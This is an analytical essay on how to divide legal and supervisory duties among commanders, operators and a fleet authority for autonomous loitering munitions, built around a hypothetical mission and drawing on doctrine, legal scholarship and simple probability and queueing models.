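Suppose the twelve loitering munitions take off at 06:00 and must finish by noon. The employing commander leads a battalion and has approved the square, the six hours and the target type. A team of operators sits in a vehicle 30 km away. The team is large enough to follow the video feeds and can abort a dive or recall a munition. Its shift changes at 09:00. The fleet authority is an office in the capital that issues the munitions' software, keeps their test results and can ground the type. At 08:50, a column of refugees on tractors enters the square.

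If a munition then hits a tractor, an inquiry might find fault with the engineers who trained the software on too few pictures of farm vehicles, the officials who accepted the test results, the commander who chose a square with a road through it, or the operator who saw the column. Blame can be assigned afterwards, but a division of duties has to work at 08:50, while the strike can still be prevented. Much of the literature treats assigning blame and dividing duties as the same problem, although a solution to one may do little to solve the other.

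### Giving the duty to the commander

In *Who's to Blame*, Overcash assigns responsibility to the commander who ordered an autonomous weapon's use, after ruling out the person who launched it and its programmers. Whoever launches the weapon probably has no control over it or its choice of targets afterwards, so it makes little sense to hold that person accountable for a breach of the law. Responsibility is hard to assign among programmers because so many people contribute to the software, and even its engineers may be unable to reconstruct why it selected one target over another. Overcash argues that commanders must have a reasonable understanding of a weapon before they deploy it, and that this makes them responsible for any problems with its programming.

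There is some tension in this argument, because if the software is too opaque for its own engineers, a battalion commander will not understand it either. The conclusion holds only if "understanding" means something more modest, such as knowing how often the munition mistakes a tractor for an armoured vehicle, and in what conditions. A commander can know that if the fleet authority has measured it and passed on the figure, so even the proposal that puts everything on the commander depends on that authority.

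The step in the argument that excuses the operator works for munitions that accept no commands after launch, but not for these twelve, because their operators can abort. Overcash writes about the person who launches the weapon, whereas the operators on this mission watch it for hours and see things that the commander, who may be in a briefing at 08:50, does not.

Cherry and Johnson, two American officers who taught law at the Naval War College, conclude in *Maintaining Command and Control (C2) of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the existing law of armed conflict, together with responsible state policy and practice, provides enough command and control. That may be right about the decision to use a weapon, for which armed forces have long-established procedures. It is less convincing for the hours after launch, because existing procedures mostly assume that a person is choosing the targets.

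### Spreading it from designers to operators

A three-part series in the journal *International Law Studies* treats human control as judgements that people make throughout a weapon's life. According to Just Security's summary, *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*, designers and developers exercise judgement when they choose training data, machine learning techniques and the layout of the operator's screen. Commanders do so when they decide whether to use the weapon and on what terms, and when they oversee training, updates and maintenance in their units. Only operators guide the weapon by authorising adjustments, observe it in real time, and terminate attacks that might break the law or go beyond the mission.

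The series deliberately gives operators a limited role. They may have the least control of the three groups, and *Just Security* recommends using the earlier stages to compensate for their weaknesses.

Evidence from Afghanistan suggests that armed forces should not rely too heavily on the last person in the sequence of decisions. CNA (2018), an American research organisation, attributes about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused there to misidentification. In one case, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. But US forces were choosing the targets themselves, so the figure is weak evidence about operators who supervise a machine's choices. It also doesn't show that earlier decisions are more reliable.

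Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* describes the whole debate as one about allocating roles. It includes a case where the fault lay in decisions made before the weapon was used. In May 1999 an American satellite-guided bomb hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists and injuring more than 20 people. The bomb flew to the location its planners had specified, which they had mistaken for that of a Yugoslav government office. The article proposes replacing "meaningful human control" with human certification of the weapons, but a certified bomb would still have hit the embassy.

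By 08:50 the designers' work is long finished. Their choices still affect what happens, because even the best operator will fail with a screen that shows tractors and armoured vehicles as identical red squares. But of the people in the series, only the commander and the operators can still act, and their duties overlap. If an operator moves the search away from the road, that could count as guiding the munitions or as changing the mission limits, which belong to the commander.

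### Commanding a machine like a subordinate

Officers already supervise subordinates without controlling their every step. Under mission command, NATO's overarching command philosophy, a leader sets an operation's purpose, desired result and acceptable risk, and subordinates decide how to achieve that result. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) proposes that people should command autonomous machines in much the same way.

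They object that human control undoes the benefits of autonomy, because it needs a link that the enemy can jam and slows the machine to human speed. Command requires only that a person express the intent and limits in a form the machine can process. They take the term from a 2023 paper by Devitt, who used it more specifically for directives that set in advance what a weapon may do in various situations, like the instructions patients leave for when they are too ill to give any.

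Hepworth and colleagues illustrate the proposal with an invented rescue. An uncrewed ground vehicle has to take an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. The commander chooses a partly covered route over a faster, exposed one and a slower, hidden one, and orders the vehicle to put concealment before speed. If a deviation would add more than 5% to the journey time, the vehicle must notify the commander and recommend what to do. A fallen tree blocks the track, and a detour would add 7%. The vehicle's message fails to get through, and it takes the detour anyway. The notification arrives when the vehicle is partway round, and the commander approves. Hepworth and colleagues count this as the kind of initiative a good human subordinate would show.

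A weapon that exceeded its limits like this without operator input would break the American directive. The commander could also have redirected the vehicle if the detour had been a mistake, whereas approval given after a munition has dived makes no difference to the people underneath.

The paper reports, from earlier work by Bunker, that the mission command principles of risk acceptance and competence apply to machines, while shared understanding, intent, orders and disciplined initiative apply in part. Mutual trust does not apply, because a commander can have confidence in a munition but the munition cannot return it.

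The missing trust matters because in a human unit it comes with a second person who can exercise judgement and be held responsible. Cherry and Johnson also compare an autonomous system to a subordinate unit, a platoon of Marines free to choose how it carries out its mission within its orders, the law and the rules of engagement. But the platoon has a lieutenant, who can refuse an unlawful order, recognise that the situation is very different from the one in the briefing, and be sent to prison. Both the commander and the lieutenant must answer for the result, but when a commander delegates to a munition, only the commander must answer for it, despite having less influence over what happens.

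Hepworth and colleagues would hold the military unit accountable, through its shared controls and norms. They argue that talk of an accountability gap is misleading because a chain of human decisions always leads to the deployment of a weapon. That chain exists, but it need not include anyone whose job was to act at 08:50. A battalion can lose its munitions or its reputation, but the International Criminal Court cannot try it, because the court tries only individuals.

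An institution could provide part of what the lieutenant does. *Autonomous Systems Auftragstaktik and Governance*, an article in the Australian defence journal The Forge, argues that mission command over autonomous systems depends on governance. (*Auftragstaktik* is the Prussian doctrine from which mission command developed.) Somebody has to check that procedures agree with higher instructions, that the system follows the procedures, and that it achieves its intended results. Commanders get much of this assurance about a lieutenant from years of training and shared service, but the fleet authority would have to produce it deliberately for the munitions.

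An order with a reporting threshold, such as the 5%, is also worth keeping because the threshold can mark when a decision returns to a person. In the rescue story, "notify me" left it unclear whether the vehicle had to wait for an answer, and an order for a weapon should make that clear.

### Judgement over the whole engagement

In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College monograph, Deveraux (2026) also argues that the debate focuses too much on the final moments of a strike. Deveraux argues that Pentagon policy should define appropriate human judgement throughout the engagement instead of concentrating on what an operator can do after activation. The existing directive uses the word "appropriate" nearly two dozen times without specifying what a commander should do before using the weapon.

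The framework has four parts. *Certification* would put an organisation such as the Army's artillery school in charge of doctrine and training for these weapons, and require operators to earn a formal qualification. *Authority* would be a matter of policy on which level of command may release which weapon. A division or joint task force might control munitions that operate deep in enemy territory, and a brigade or even a battalion might control less contentious ones. *Restrictions* would include a planning checklist covering flight paths, engagement areas, targets and how long a weapon may operate without human contact. *Accountability* would require investigations of unintended attacks and reports to everyone involved in developing, training with or using the weapon, perhaps through a database like the one for aviation mishaps.

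Deveraux builds on principles that Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, published with the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2021). Work describes an engagement as a sequence of actions that ends with an attack on the intended target. He considers the standard of human judgement met if the sequence follows directly from a deliberate human decision to carry out a lawful attack. Deveraux therefore wants policy to affirm that proper planning by a trained and certified staff provides enough human judgement to launch.

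Deveraux concludes from this that people always control autonomous weapons, because they design them, give them missions and decide when and where to use them. Deveraux would redefine the "loop" to include all of this, so that no weapon could be outside human control. Under the definition used by the Dutch advisory bodies, by contrast, nobody can stop an autonomous weapon. Both definitions settle in advance whether people control a weapon, although that can change from minute to minute. If jamming cuts off the operators at 08:50, the munitions are still under human control in Deveraux's sense, but nobody can turn them away from the refugees.

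The practical proposals are better than the definition. They would put a specific level of command in charge of each launch, require the people involved to qualify for their work, and send reports of mistakes to those who can correct them. They offer less for the hours between launch and report. But judgement "throughout the engagement process", taken literally, includes those hours, and the duty to suspend an attack continues through them however good the planning was.

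### Diffused duties and the moral crumple zone

The usual objection to dividing the duty is that no one then answers for the whole. Sanders (2024), in *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict*, warns that people in such a system may assume legal compliance is someone else's responsibility. Sanders, who served as a signals and legal officer in the Australian Army, adds that one could make the same criticism of most modern military processes.

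Some invented figures show how this could happen. Suppose a software fault has to get past an engineer, a reviewer, the commander and an operator. If each would catch 80% of such faults, independently of the others, the chance that all four miss one is

0.2⁴ = 0.0016,

or one in 625. But if each relies on the other three and catches only 30%, the chance becomes 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24. One careful person working alone would miss only 20%. Independence is also a generous assumption, because all four may be relying on the same test report.

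Blame often falls on one person even when control was shared. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest operator takes the blame despite having had limited control, and this protects the technological system rather than a person.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water drain away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. The president's commission described systemic problems at the plant but also wrote that the accident would have been a minor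 incident "except for human failures". Managers had known for weeks about a clogged part of the water system and had kept the reactor running.

Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while a safety driver was at the wheel. Prosecutors later decided not to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment.

Elish chose these accidents to illustrate an idea, so they do not show how often it happens. The operators at Three Mile Island did make mistakes. Still, the operator at 08:50 is in a similar position, as the last person who could have stopped the munition, and an investigator will probably find that operator's name in the log before anyone else's. *Just Security* describes operators as the final safeguard, though not the only one, and acknowledges that they may have the least control. Careless investigators could focus on the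 operator's role as the final safeguard and overlook how little control the operator may have had.

Defenders of a shared duty can reply that the problem is vagueness. Both Sanders and Just Security want states to spell out who is responsible for what. But a list of separate duties does not by itself make anyone responsible for the whole, and holding the commander responsible helps fill that gap. A commander who employs the weapon can delegate the watching and remain responsible for whether anyone is watching, whether those watching have the means to stop an attack, and whether the parts of the arrangement work together. Operators then answer for their own acts within that arrangement. If operators commit crimes, the commander may also face prosecution under command responsibility.

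We can answer Elish by matching each person's duty to their power. A working paper for the UN expert group, *CCW/GGE.1/2019/WP.7* (2019), calls supervision, intervention and the ability to deactivate a weapon "absolute minimum requirements". It adds that the design must allow meaningful and timely intervention, and that even this does not solve every problem. An operator who lacked clear information, enough time or a working abort command should not have to answer for failing to stop the attack. The inquiry should turn to whoever assigned the operator an impossible task.

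Overcash's argument would remove the operator's duty altogether, which would also prevent unfair blame. But the operator is the only person who can see the refugees, and would then have no duty to protect them.

### How forward air controllers divide control

Armed forces already divide control over air strikes near their own troops. A forward air controller, usually a specialist on the ground, directs the attacking aircraft on behalf of the local commander. An older edition of the American manual on close air support, *JP 3-09.3*, describes three types of control.

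Under Type 1, the controller must see both the target and the attacking aircraft, judge from the aircraft's approach where its weapon will land, and clear each attack individually. Type 2 also requires clearance for every attack, but the controller may not be able to see the aircraft or the target, for example at night or when the aircraft is too high. An observer or another sensor can supply the targeting information. Under Type 3, a single clearance covers several attacks within one engagement. The controller sets restrictions, such as a time window, an area and a specific target set, and the aircrew reads them back. The controller then clears the crew to engage and monitors the attacks. Under all three types, the controller keeps the authority to abort.

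The commander gives guidance on which type of control to use, based on the risks, and can let the controller decide under certain conditions. Senior commanders may restrict the choice, but under the manual they should leave it to the lowest-level supported commander where possible. If the type of control has to change after an attack has begun, the controller should abort the attack and brief the crew again.

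Type 3 resembles the munitions' mission in that one clearance covers many attacks within a set area, period and target type, and somebody can still abort. Unlike the munitions, a pilot under Type 3 can look at a tractor, doubt that it is a tank, and ask. The controller also needs to see the target or have accurate real-time information about it before giving the clearance, whereas at 06:00 nobody knows which vehicles the munitions will find. If operators take over the pilot's role as well as the controller's, they need at least as good a view of the target as a pilot would have.

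The U.S. Air Force's *Joint Terminal Attack Controller (JTAC) Training Program* (2023) sets minimum standards for training, certifying and qualifying its controllers. The commander therefore delegates authority to a controller whose competence an institution has checked. Deveraux proposes a similar arrangement for operators of autonomous weapons.

Closer control is not always safer. The manual warns against attaching a fixed level of risk to each type, since Type 2 with satellite positioning and digital targeting may reduce the danger more than Type 1. Close control can also impose unnecessary steps. Writing about air operations, Major Brady (2020) describes a strike based on a real one in the campaign against Islamic State. An aircrew had found a column of vehicles 40 km from the nearest friendly troops, yet controllers hundreds of kilometres away ran the attack under Type 2 by satellite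 radio, one bomb at a time. Brady objects to using close air support procedures where there was no risk of hitting friendly forces. Protecting civilians might be a better reason for close control than protecting friendly troops was in that case, but a commander should know what danger the extra clearances are meant to prevent.

The law could require different types of human control for different uses of autonomous weapons. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) slightly modify Noel Sharkey's five-level scale of human control and propose "if-then" rules. The "if" part describes the mission, the place and how the weapon performs its tasks, and the "then" part sets the type of control required. Such a rule might let a weapon choose targets under supervision in an empty desert but require approval of each attack once refugees enter the area, though someone would still have to notice the refugees and announce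 the change.

### Australia's System of Control

Australia presented a longer sequence to the UN expert group in 2019. Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS* records that its paper, *Australia's System of Control and Applications for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, accompanied a working paper from the year before. According to Sanders, the system has nine stages, starting with the government's strategic priorities. Later stages include testing and a legal review before the weapon enters service. Rules of engagement and targeting directives then govern its use, and an evaluation after the action feeds lessons back into every stage.

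Sanders uses a rifle to explain the idea. Before a soldier fires, a government has decided to buy the rifle, testers have checked that it works and meets legal standards, instructors have taught the soldier to use it, and commanders have limited when the soldier may shoot. On this view, good design and deployment controls could allow an autonomous weapon to carry out lawful strikes with no human intervention after the decision to deploy it. Controls at the programming or deployment stage can also prevent a munition from being used in changing conditions where it cannot assess whether an attack is proportionate.

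Modern militaries already do most of this, which Sanders counts as both a strength and a weakness because armed forces can adopt the model easily but can also adopt it without changing anything. The model does not yet specify how well a machine must perform to pass each stage, or which legal judgements people must make in real time.

The Australian sequence is also limited for the 08:50 mission because it arranges controls by stage rather than by person. Rules of engagement can forbid attacks on refugees, but a person has to apply them to the tractors on the screen. The forward air control manual is more useful here because it specifies who gives each clearance and who can withdraw it.

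### Duties with no holder, or with two

Each of the four proposals would leave different people able to stop the attack. Overcash relies on the commander's decision before launch. The *International Law Studies* series gives the task to the operators. Hepworth and colleagues would have the munitions apply the commander's intent, with people monitoring them. Deveraux wants the planning staff to anticipate the problem. A battalion could combine all four and still have gaps, depending on how it words its order.

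The order for the twelve munitions might seem to cover supervision fully if it required the employing commander to authorise the mission, operators to monitor the munitions and abort attacks where necessary, and the unit to report incidents.

| Duty | Holder under the order | Gap or overlap | Clearer rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorise the mission | Employing commander | One holder | No change |
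| Watch | "Operators" | **No holder** for any particular munition | One named operator for each munition |
| Stop an attack | "Operators" | **Several holders** | Any operator may; the one watching that munition must |
| Stop the whole mission | Commander, and perhaps operators | **Possibly two holders** | Either may, without asking the other |
| Resume after a stop | Nobody | **No holder** | Employing commander, or one named deputy in the commander's absence |
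| Take over at shift change | Nobody | **No holder** | Outgoing operator keeps the duty until the incoming one accepts it |
| Report to the commander | "The unit" | **No named holder** | Operator who was watching |
| Report to the fleet authority | "The unit" | **No named holder** | Employing commander |

Having two holders does less harm in some rows than in others. If two people may stop an attack, the likely result is a missed target. That can be serious, since an armoured vehicle that escapes may kill friendly troops an hour later, but the munition can often look for it again. If two people may resume an attack, one of them can undo a stop without knowing the reason for it. For example, an operator pauses a munition at 08:52 because of the tractors. At 09:05 the new shift finds it circling over what now looks like a quiet road and resumes the attack, while the column is resting under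 some trees. This would be less likely if only one person could lift the stop and had to hear the reason for it first.

It is safer to share permission to stop an attack than to share the duty to stop it. When four operators all have the duty, each may assume that another is dealing with it, so in the table everyone has permission but one person is responsible for each munition. Naming one operator settles who watches each munition, but on the British interpretation of Article 57 it does not excuse the others if they see the refugees first, since they too are able and allowed to stop the attack.

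The order is written as if the duty passes to the next operator at the 09:00 shift change. Forward air controllers follow a better practice and clear a crew to attack only after it has read back the restrictions. An incoming operator could likewise repeat which munitions are active, which are on hold and why. The outgoing operator would stay at the screen until this was done, even if it took until 09:10.

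The fleet authority's one clear power is to ground the type, but the order does not cover a grounding at 08:00, when twelve munitions are already in the air. The commander might reasonably think that grounding applies only to later launches. A grounding notice should therefore state whether commanders must recall munitions in flight, and someone in the battalion must be assigned to receive it.

Information also has to pass from the operator up to the fleet authority. If an operator aborts a weapon's dive on a tractor, the battalion may decide there was no "incident" to report because nobody was hurt. But the abort could be the fleet authority's first sign that its software misclassifies tractors as armoured vehicles.

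## Setting limits and an expiry time

In the order for the twelve munitions, the employing commander alone authorises the mission. The munitions will choose their own targets, so the commander controls them mainly through the mission limits, which set what they may attack, where, for how long and under what conditions. The American directive requires weapons to respect limits of time and area but leaves commanders to choose those limits. A commander can also set an expiry time, after which the munitions must stop attacking unless somebody has renewed their authority.

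*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint SIPRI and ICRC report, describes limits as a way to make autonomous weapons predictable enough for the commander to be reasonably certain of their effects.

### Three classes of limit

Boulanin and colleagues divide the limits into three classes. Limits on the *weapon* cover its target types, area, period and effects, along with fail-safes that make it stop, return or destroy itself if it malfunctions or leaves its area. Limits on the *environment* keep civilians away from the weapon, for example with barriers and warning signs on land or an exclusion zone at sea. Limits on *human–machine interaction* determine how people supervise the weapon and intervene. An order for the twelve munitions could include limits from all three classes.

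| Class | Limit | Protects against | Military cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon | Attack only tracked armoured vehicles | Strikes on cars and lorries | Enemy supply lorries get through |
| Weapon | Stay inside the square and 500 m from its clinic | Strikes beside the clinic or where nobody has checked for civilians | Targets escape over the edge or park near the clinic |
| Weapon | Stop at noon | Attacks based on an old picture | Munitions with fuel left go unused |
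| Weapon | Pause after three dives | The same error twelve times over | A large column gets time to scatter |
| Weapon | Return if navigation fails | Attacks outside the square | A minor fault can end a munition's mission |
| Environment | Close the road at both ends | Civilians driving into the square | Needs troops on the spot and warns the enemy |
| Interaction | Keep a video link and an abort command | Errors that the other limits miss | Needs operators and a radio link that the enemy can jam |

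A limit on target type works best for objects that are military by nature. As Boulanin and colleagues point out, a warship is likely to remain a military objective throughout a mission, whereas a bridge may stop being one when its use changes. Armoured vehicles are nearly as safe a choice as warships, but a munition can only compare sensor readings, such as heat, speed and shape, with a stored profile. A tractor may happen to match the profile, and a tank whose crew is trying to surrender will still match it.

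Commanders can make the munitions stricter if they accept more missed targets. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the Loop*, argue against a ban on autonomous weapons and suggest setting two thresholds before launch, one for doubt about a target's identity and one for civilian harm. They think that valuing an enemy tank at one civilian life would generally be reasonable in intense fighting. But they acknowledge that destroying a tank firing on friendly troops brings a greater advantage than destroying one far from the front. The threshold for civilian harm therefore has to be conservative, or the commander must be able to adjust it. If the enemy begins to retreat in the third hour, the number entered at 06:00 may allow civilian deaths that have become excessive, even though every munition is still within its limits.

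Concern about area and duration helped end at least one weapon programme. CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) describes LOCAAS, an American weapon developed after the 1991 Gulf War to hunt mobile missile launchers. It could search 160 km², about one and a half times the area of the twelve munitions' square. LOCAAS passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because Pentagon leaders thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high, especially over larger areas or longer missions. A data link could have solved the problem, but it would have added cost and given the enemy something to attack.

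CAPTOR, an American deep-water mine fielded in 1979, had less need for a short time limit. It used sound to detect submarines and released a torpedo at hostile ones, but not at surface ships. There were no civilians at that depth, and friendly crews knew where the minefields were. Limiting a weapon to a narrow type of target in an empty environment can thus offset the risk of letting it operate for a long time.

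Tight limits on where a weapon may search make it less effective against a moving enemy. An armoured column driving at 20 km/h can cross a square 10 km wide in half an hour. The Tomahawk anti-ship missile of the 1980s addressed this by searching the whole area its target could have reached since launch. That made it more likely to find the ship, but a wider search can also include more neutral vessels.

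Limits on the environment are hard to enforce on land. Boulanin and colleagues note that fences and warning signs around minefields failed to protect civilians, and that a 1997 treaty banned anti-personnel mines. Closing a road in enemy territory may be impossible.

In the CNAS principles, Robert Work objects to requiring live supervision for every weapon. He gives the example of a bomb that releases 40 small munitions, each of which attacks within seconds. Supervising them all would take 40 operators, and a blanket requirement might drive commanders back to less precise, unguided weapons. The objection is weaker for munitions that search for six hours, because most of that time passes before any of them attacks.

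### Positive and procedural control

Air defence forces have terms for how much a commander decides in advance. Under *positive control*, a person clears each engagement after identifying and tracking the aircraft electronically. Under *procedural control*, the crew follows standing rules about what it may shoot at.

The US Army's air and missile defence manual, *FM 3-01* (2020), calls for a mix of direct orders and procedural control that varies by weapon. Crews of the Patriot missile system typically wait for an order before engaging an aircraft. Crews of Avenger, a short-range system, more often work under procedural control, because small, low-flying drones leave no time to ask higher command for permission.

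One of the standing rules is the weapons control status, which has three settings:

- Weapons hold: fire only in self-defence or on orders from higher authority.
- Weapons tight: fire only at targets identified as hostile. This is the normal status.
- Weapons free: fire at any target not positively identified as friendly.

Weapons tight and weapons free have different rules for unknown objects. Weapons tight forbids attacking a tractor that nobody can identify, while weapons free may allow it. Weapons free might be acceptable in airspace closed to airliners, but it would be reckless over a road, because nobody can positively identify every passing civilian as friendly.

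The commander's approval at 06:00 puts the munitions under procedural control for six hours. Under *FM 3-01*, commanders declare a weapons control status for a particular area and time, so the whole square does not need to have the same status. At 08:50, the commander could put a strip along the road on weapons hold and leave the rest of the square at weapons tight.

The U.S. Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025), a non-binding doctrine paper, lists weapons control status among the tools that a senior air defence commander may delegate to the tactical level. Operators could be allowed to tighten the status while only the commander could loosen it, as with stopping and resuming an attack. American doctrine already has a similar rule for air raid warnings, under which subordinate commanders may issue a higher warning than their superiors have set but not a lower one.

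In air defence, missiles already in flight may continue to their targets after a "cease fire" order, but after "hold fire" the crew must stop them if that is technically possible. An order with an expiry time should likewise state which rule applies to munitions in flight, such as one that is diving at 06:30 when authority expires.

### Signing for decisions in advance

Devitt's advance control directives, modelled on patients' advance instructions to doctors, extend procedural control. A team of commanders, lawyers and technical experts first works through possible situations in simulation. The team slows fast operations and speeds up slow ones so people can judge each decision at a human pace. For the twelve munitions, it might skip the uneventful hours and concentrate on the minutes when a vehicle appears.

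The commander then signs a directive that describes the weapon and its weaknesses, the conditions in which it can operate, and the authorised missions and parameters. The directive also sets out legal obligations, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and who is responsible for what. It covers safety procedures, the recovery of damaged equipment, and records. Devitt's list has no separate entry for an expiry time, although each directive governs a specified period.

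The commander who signs the directive must know the weapon thoroughly. Devitt suggests that the next commander up should understand the directive and accept ultimate responsibility for deploying the weapon.

A signature probably cannot create responsibility for events that nobody could foresee. On Devitt's own account, people are morally responsible only if they decide freely, know enough, and can reasonably foresee the consequences. A commander who received only selected facts does not meet those conditions, even after signing. Signing may still be useful because it establishes who must answer an inquiry's questions, though having to answer them does not make that person blameworthy.

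Whether an event was foreseeable depends largely on how broadly it is described. Nobody could have known at 06:00 that refugees on tractors would arrive at 08:50, but anyone could have foreseen that civilians might enter the square within six hours. A commander who made no provision for that would be responsible for the omission. Unforeseeability is a better excuse for something like a software fault that careful testing failed to reveal. Preparing a directive also weakens the excuse, because a commander who has rehearsed an event in simulation cannot call it unforeseeable.

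Devitt acknowledges a wealth of evidence that advance care directives, the medical precedent, have little connection with the outcomes that matter, partly because patients' conditions change in ways that are hard to plan for. Devitt replies that people can restrict a machine to a few functions and that it will not change its mind. That makes the weapon easier to plan for, but conditions where it operates can still change. The two cases also differ morally, because patients decide about their own bodies while the commander takes risks with other people's lives.

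### How long the authority should last

Schmitt and Thurnher give a legal reason for an expiry time. As more time passes since a person last programmed the weapon, the risk of results the commander did not anticipate grows, and the decision to use the weapon generally becomes less reasonable. They do not specify how long is too long, but a simple model gives a first estimate.

Suppose reconnaissance finds no civilians in the square at 06:00, and civilian vehicles then enter at random at an average rate of 0.2 an hour, or one every five hours. The chance that at least one has entered after *t* hours is

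1 − exp(−0.2*t*).

The chance is 18% after one hour, 43% by 08:50 and 70% after six hours. To keep it below 10%, the commander must renew the authority at least every −ln(0.9)/0.2 ≈ 0.53 hours, or roughly every 30 minutes. The 10% limit is a policy choice, and a 5% limit would require renewal about every 15 minutes.

Renewal helps somebody discover a vehicle sooner, but the chance that one enters during the mission is still 70%. If vehicles stay in the square and nobody checks after launch, the expected time they are there unnoticed is 3.6 vehicle-hours (0.2 × 6²/2). Checking every half hour, and dealing with any vehicles found, cuts this to 0.3 vehicle-hours. Even if no operator noticed the column that arrives at 08:50, the 09:00 check should find it.

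The model assumes that the first check missed nobody, every renewal includes an equally thorough check of the square, vehicles arrive independently, and the rate is known and constant. It also counts vehicles that have already left. If each vehicle drives through in 15 minutes, the chance that one is in the square at any moment levels off at 1 − exp(−0.2 × 0.25), or about 5%, however long the mission lasts. Half-hourly checks would miss half of these vehicles. Renewal therefore protects people who stop in the square much better than it protects people who drive through, and somebody still has to watch between renewals.

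Commanders will rarely know the true rate. If the figure of 0.2 an hour comes from seeing one vehicle in five hours, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.005 to 1.1 an hour. At 1.1 an hour, the chance of an entry within 30 minutes is 42%, and keeping it below 10% would mean renewing more often than every six minutes. A cautious commander could plan for a rate near the top of the range or order more reconnaissance. But showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.2 would take about 15 hours of observation without any vehicles.

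The rate may also change during the mission, perhaps because of the attacks. If explosions make villagers flee and the rate rises to 2 an hour, the chance of an entry in the next half hour is 63%. People who flee often travel in groups, so their vehicles do not arrive independently. If the same 0.2 vehicles an hour came in columns of ten, the chance of any entry in six hours would fall to 11%, but each entry would endanger many more people.

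Sudden changes like these can happen before a fixed interval ends, so the authority should also lapse after certain events, such as a strike near the road or a report that people are leaving a nearby village.

Renewing the authority every half hour requires eleven decisions between 06:30 and 11:30. If each comes three minutes late and the munitions hold their attacks while they wait, the mission loses 33 minutes, or about 9% of its time. Letting the authority continue unless the commander objects would avoid these pauses, but a distracted commander's silence would count as approval. The expiry time protects civilians only if the authority ends when the commander does not renew it. The order must also specify what a munition does at expiry if it has no communications link.

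Renewal might also raise the legal standard. If each renewal is a new decision to attack, the duty to do everything feasible to verify the targets applies again every half hour. This is uncertain, because Boulanin and colleagues hold that an attack starts when someone activates the weapon. On that view, a renewal might only continue an attack already under way.

### How limits fail

Staff may copy limits from the last mission, often for good reasons. Devitt expects the first directive for a weapon to take a lot of work, after which armed forces would build up a library of documents to update and reuse. But the traffic may change by next week even if the munitions' speed and sensors stay the same. An entry rate measured on a quiet day does not apply on market day, and Schmitt and Thurnher warn that information about an area's normal pattern of life goes out of date. A copied form looks as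 complete as a new one, so planners should record beside each limit when and how somebody last checked the facts behind it.

A commander who is asked for renewal every half hour may get used to approving every request, because at 0.2 vehicles an hour, no vehicle enters in about nine half-hours out of ten. Shortening the interval to 15 minutes doubles the number of requests, and an even larger share of them follow an interval in which no vehicle enters.

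Boulanin and colleagues describe a similar problem with weapons that need human approval for each target. If people approve the machine's choices without checking them, the weapon is in effect autonomous. Likewise, a commander who renews a half-hour authority eleven times without checking the situation has in effect granted a six-hour authority. The renewal form could require information that the commander can get only by checking again, such as the number of vehicles now on the road.

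The weapon cannot sense some conditions, such as whether a tank's crew is surrendering or whether the people beside the tank are civilians. A person who can see the target has to apply any limit that depends on such conditions.

Even limits that the weapon can measure may fail. Jamming can disrupt satellite navigation, so a munition might leave the square while its position reading still places it inside. Devitt describes a sensor that reports 95% confidence that it has found an enemy truck when it is pointing at cardboard cut-outs of wheels. The percentage measures how well the image fits the software's model, which may be very different from the chance that a truck is there. The error rate may therefore exceed 5% even if a commander permits attacks only above 95% confidence.

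## Staffing and training the watch

Operators have to apply any mission limit that the munitions cannot check. The employing commander must decide how many operators to assign to twelve munitions and make sure those operators can recognise a mistake.

### How many weapons one person can watch

Researchers who study teams of robots have a formula for this. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, gave that name to the number of robots one person can operate at once. It depends on the neglect time NT, which is how long the operator can leave a robot alone, and the interaction time IT, which is how long each check takes:

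number per operator = NT/IT + 1

If an operator can leave each munition alone for nine minutes and a check takes one minute, the operator can supervise at most ten munitions (9/1 + 1 = 10). Checking all ten takes ten minutes, so the operator gets back to the first just as it needs attention again and has no time for other tasks, such as answering the radio.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, point to several studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. That alone would cut the ten munitions to seven. Cummings and Mitchell also add a waiting time, WT, because a vehicle may have to wait while the operator deals with another one, or until the operator notices that something is wrong:

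number per operator = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

With two minutes of waiting, one operator can supervise 9/(1 + 2) + 1 = 4 munitions. The twelve munitions therefore need three operators, rather than the two calculated with the first formula.

To see how much waiting matters, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, most of them officers or officer cadets, each supervise four simulated aircraft attacking enemy air defences. Each person did two half-hour sessions at one of four levels of automation. Waiting caused by problems the operator had not noticed averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for problems in a queue. Including the waiting reduced the estimated capacity by between 36% and 67%. The reduction was smallest at the highest level of automation, the closest of the four to the munitions' mission, where the aircraft armed and fired unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. The percentages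 are rough because only three people worked at each level, but unnoticed problems clearly caused far more waiting than queues did.

A planner cannot simply look up the waiting time, because it depends on how many weapons each operator has. Assume that each munition needs attention at random, nine minutes after the last check on average, that checks last one minute on average, and that the operator takes the munitions in order. Standard queueing theory then gives these figures for the twelve munitions:

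| Operators | Munitions each | Share of time busy | Average wait in the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 92% | 3 min 5 s |
| 2 | 6 | 56% | 43 s |
| 3 | 4 | 39% | 21 s |

With an average wait of 43 seconds, each operator can handle about six munitions, so two operators look adequate here. But the table leaves out the problems that nobody notices. If these add 77 seconds to the average wait, bringing it to two minutes, each operator can handle only four munitions and the mission needs a third operator. So the choice between two and three operators depends largely on how quickly they notice trouble, which a unit can find out only by measuring it in exercises.

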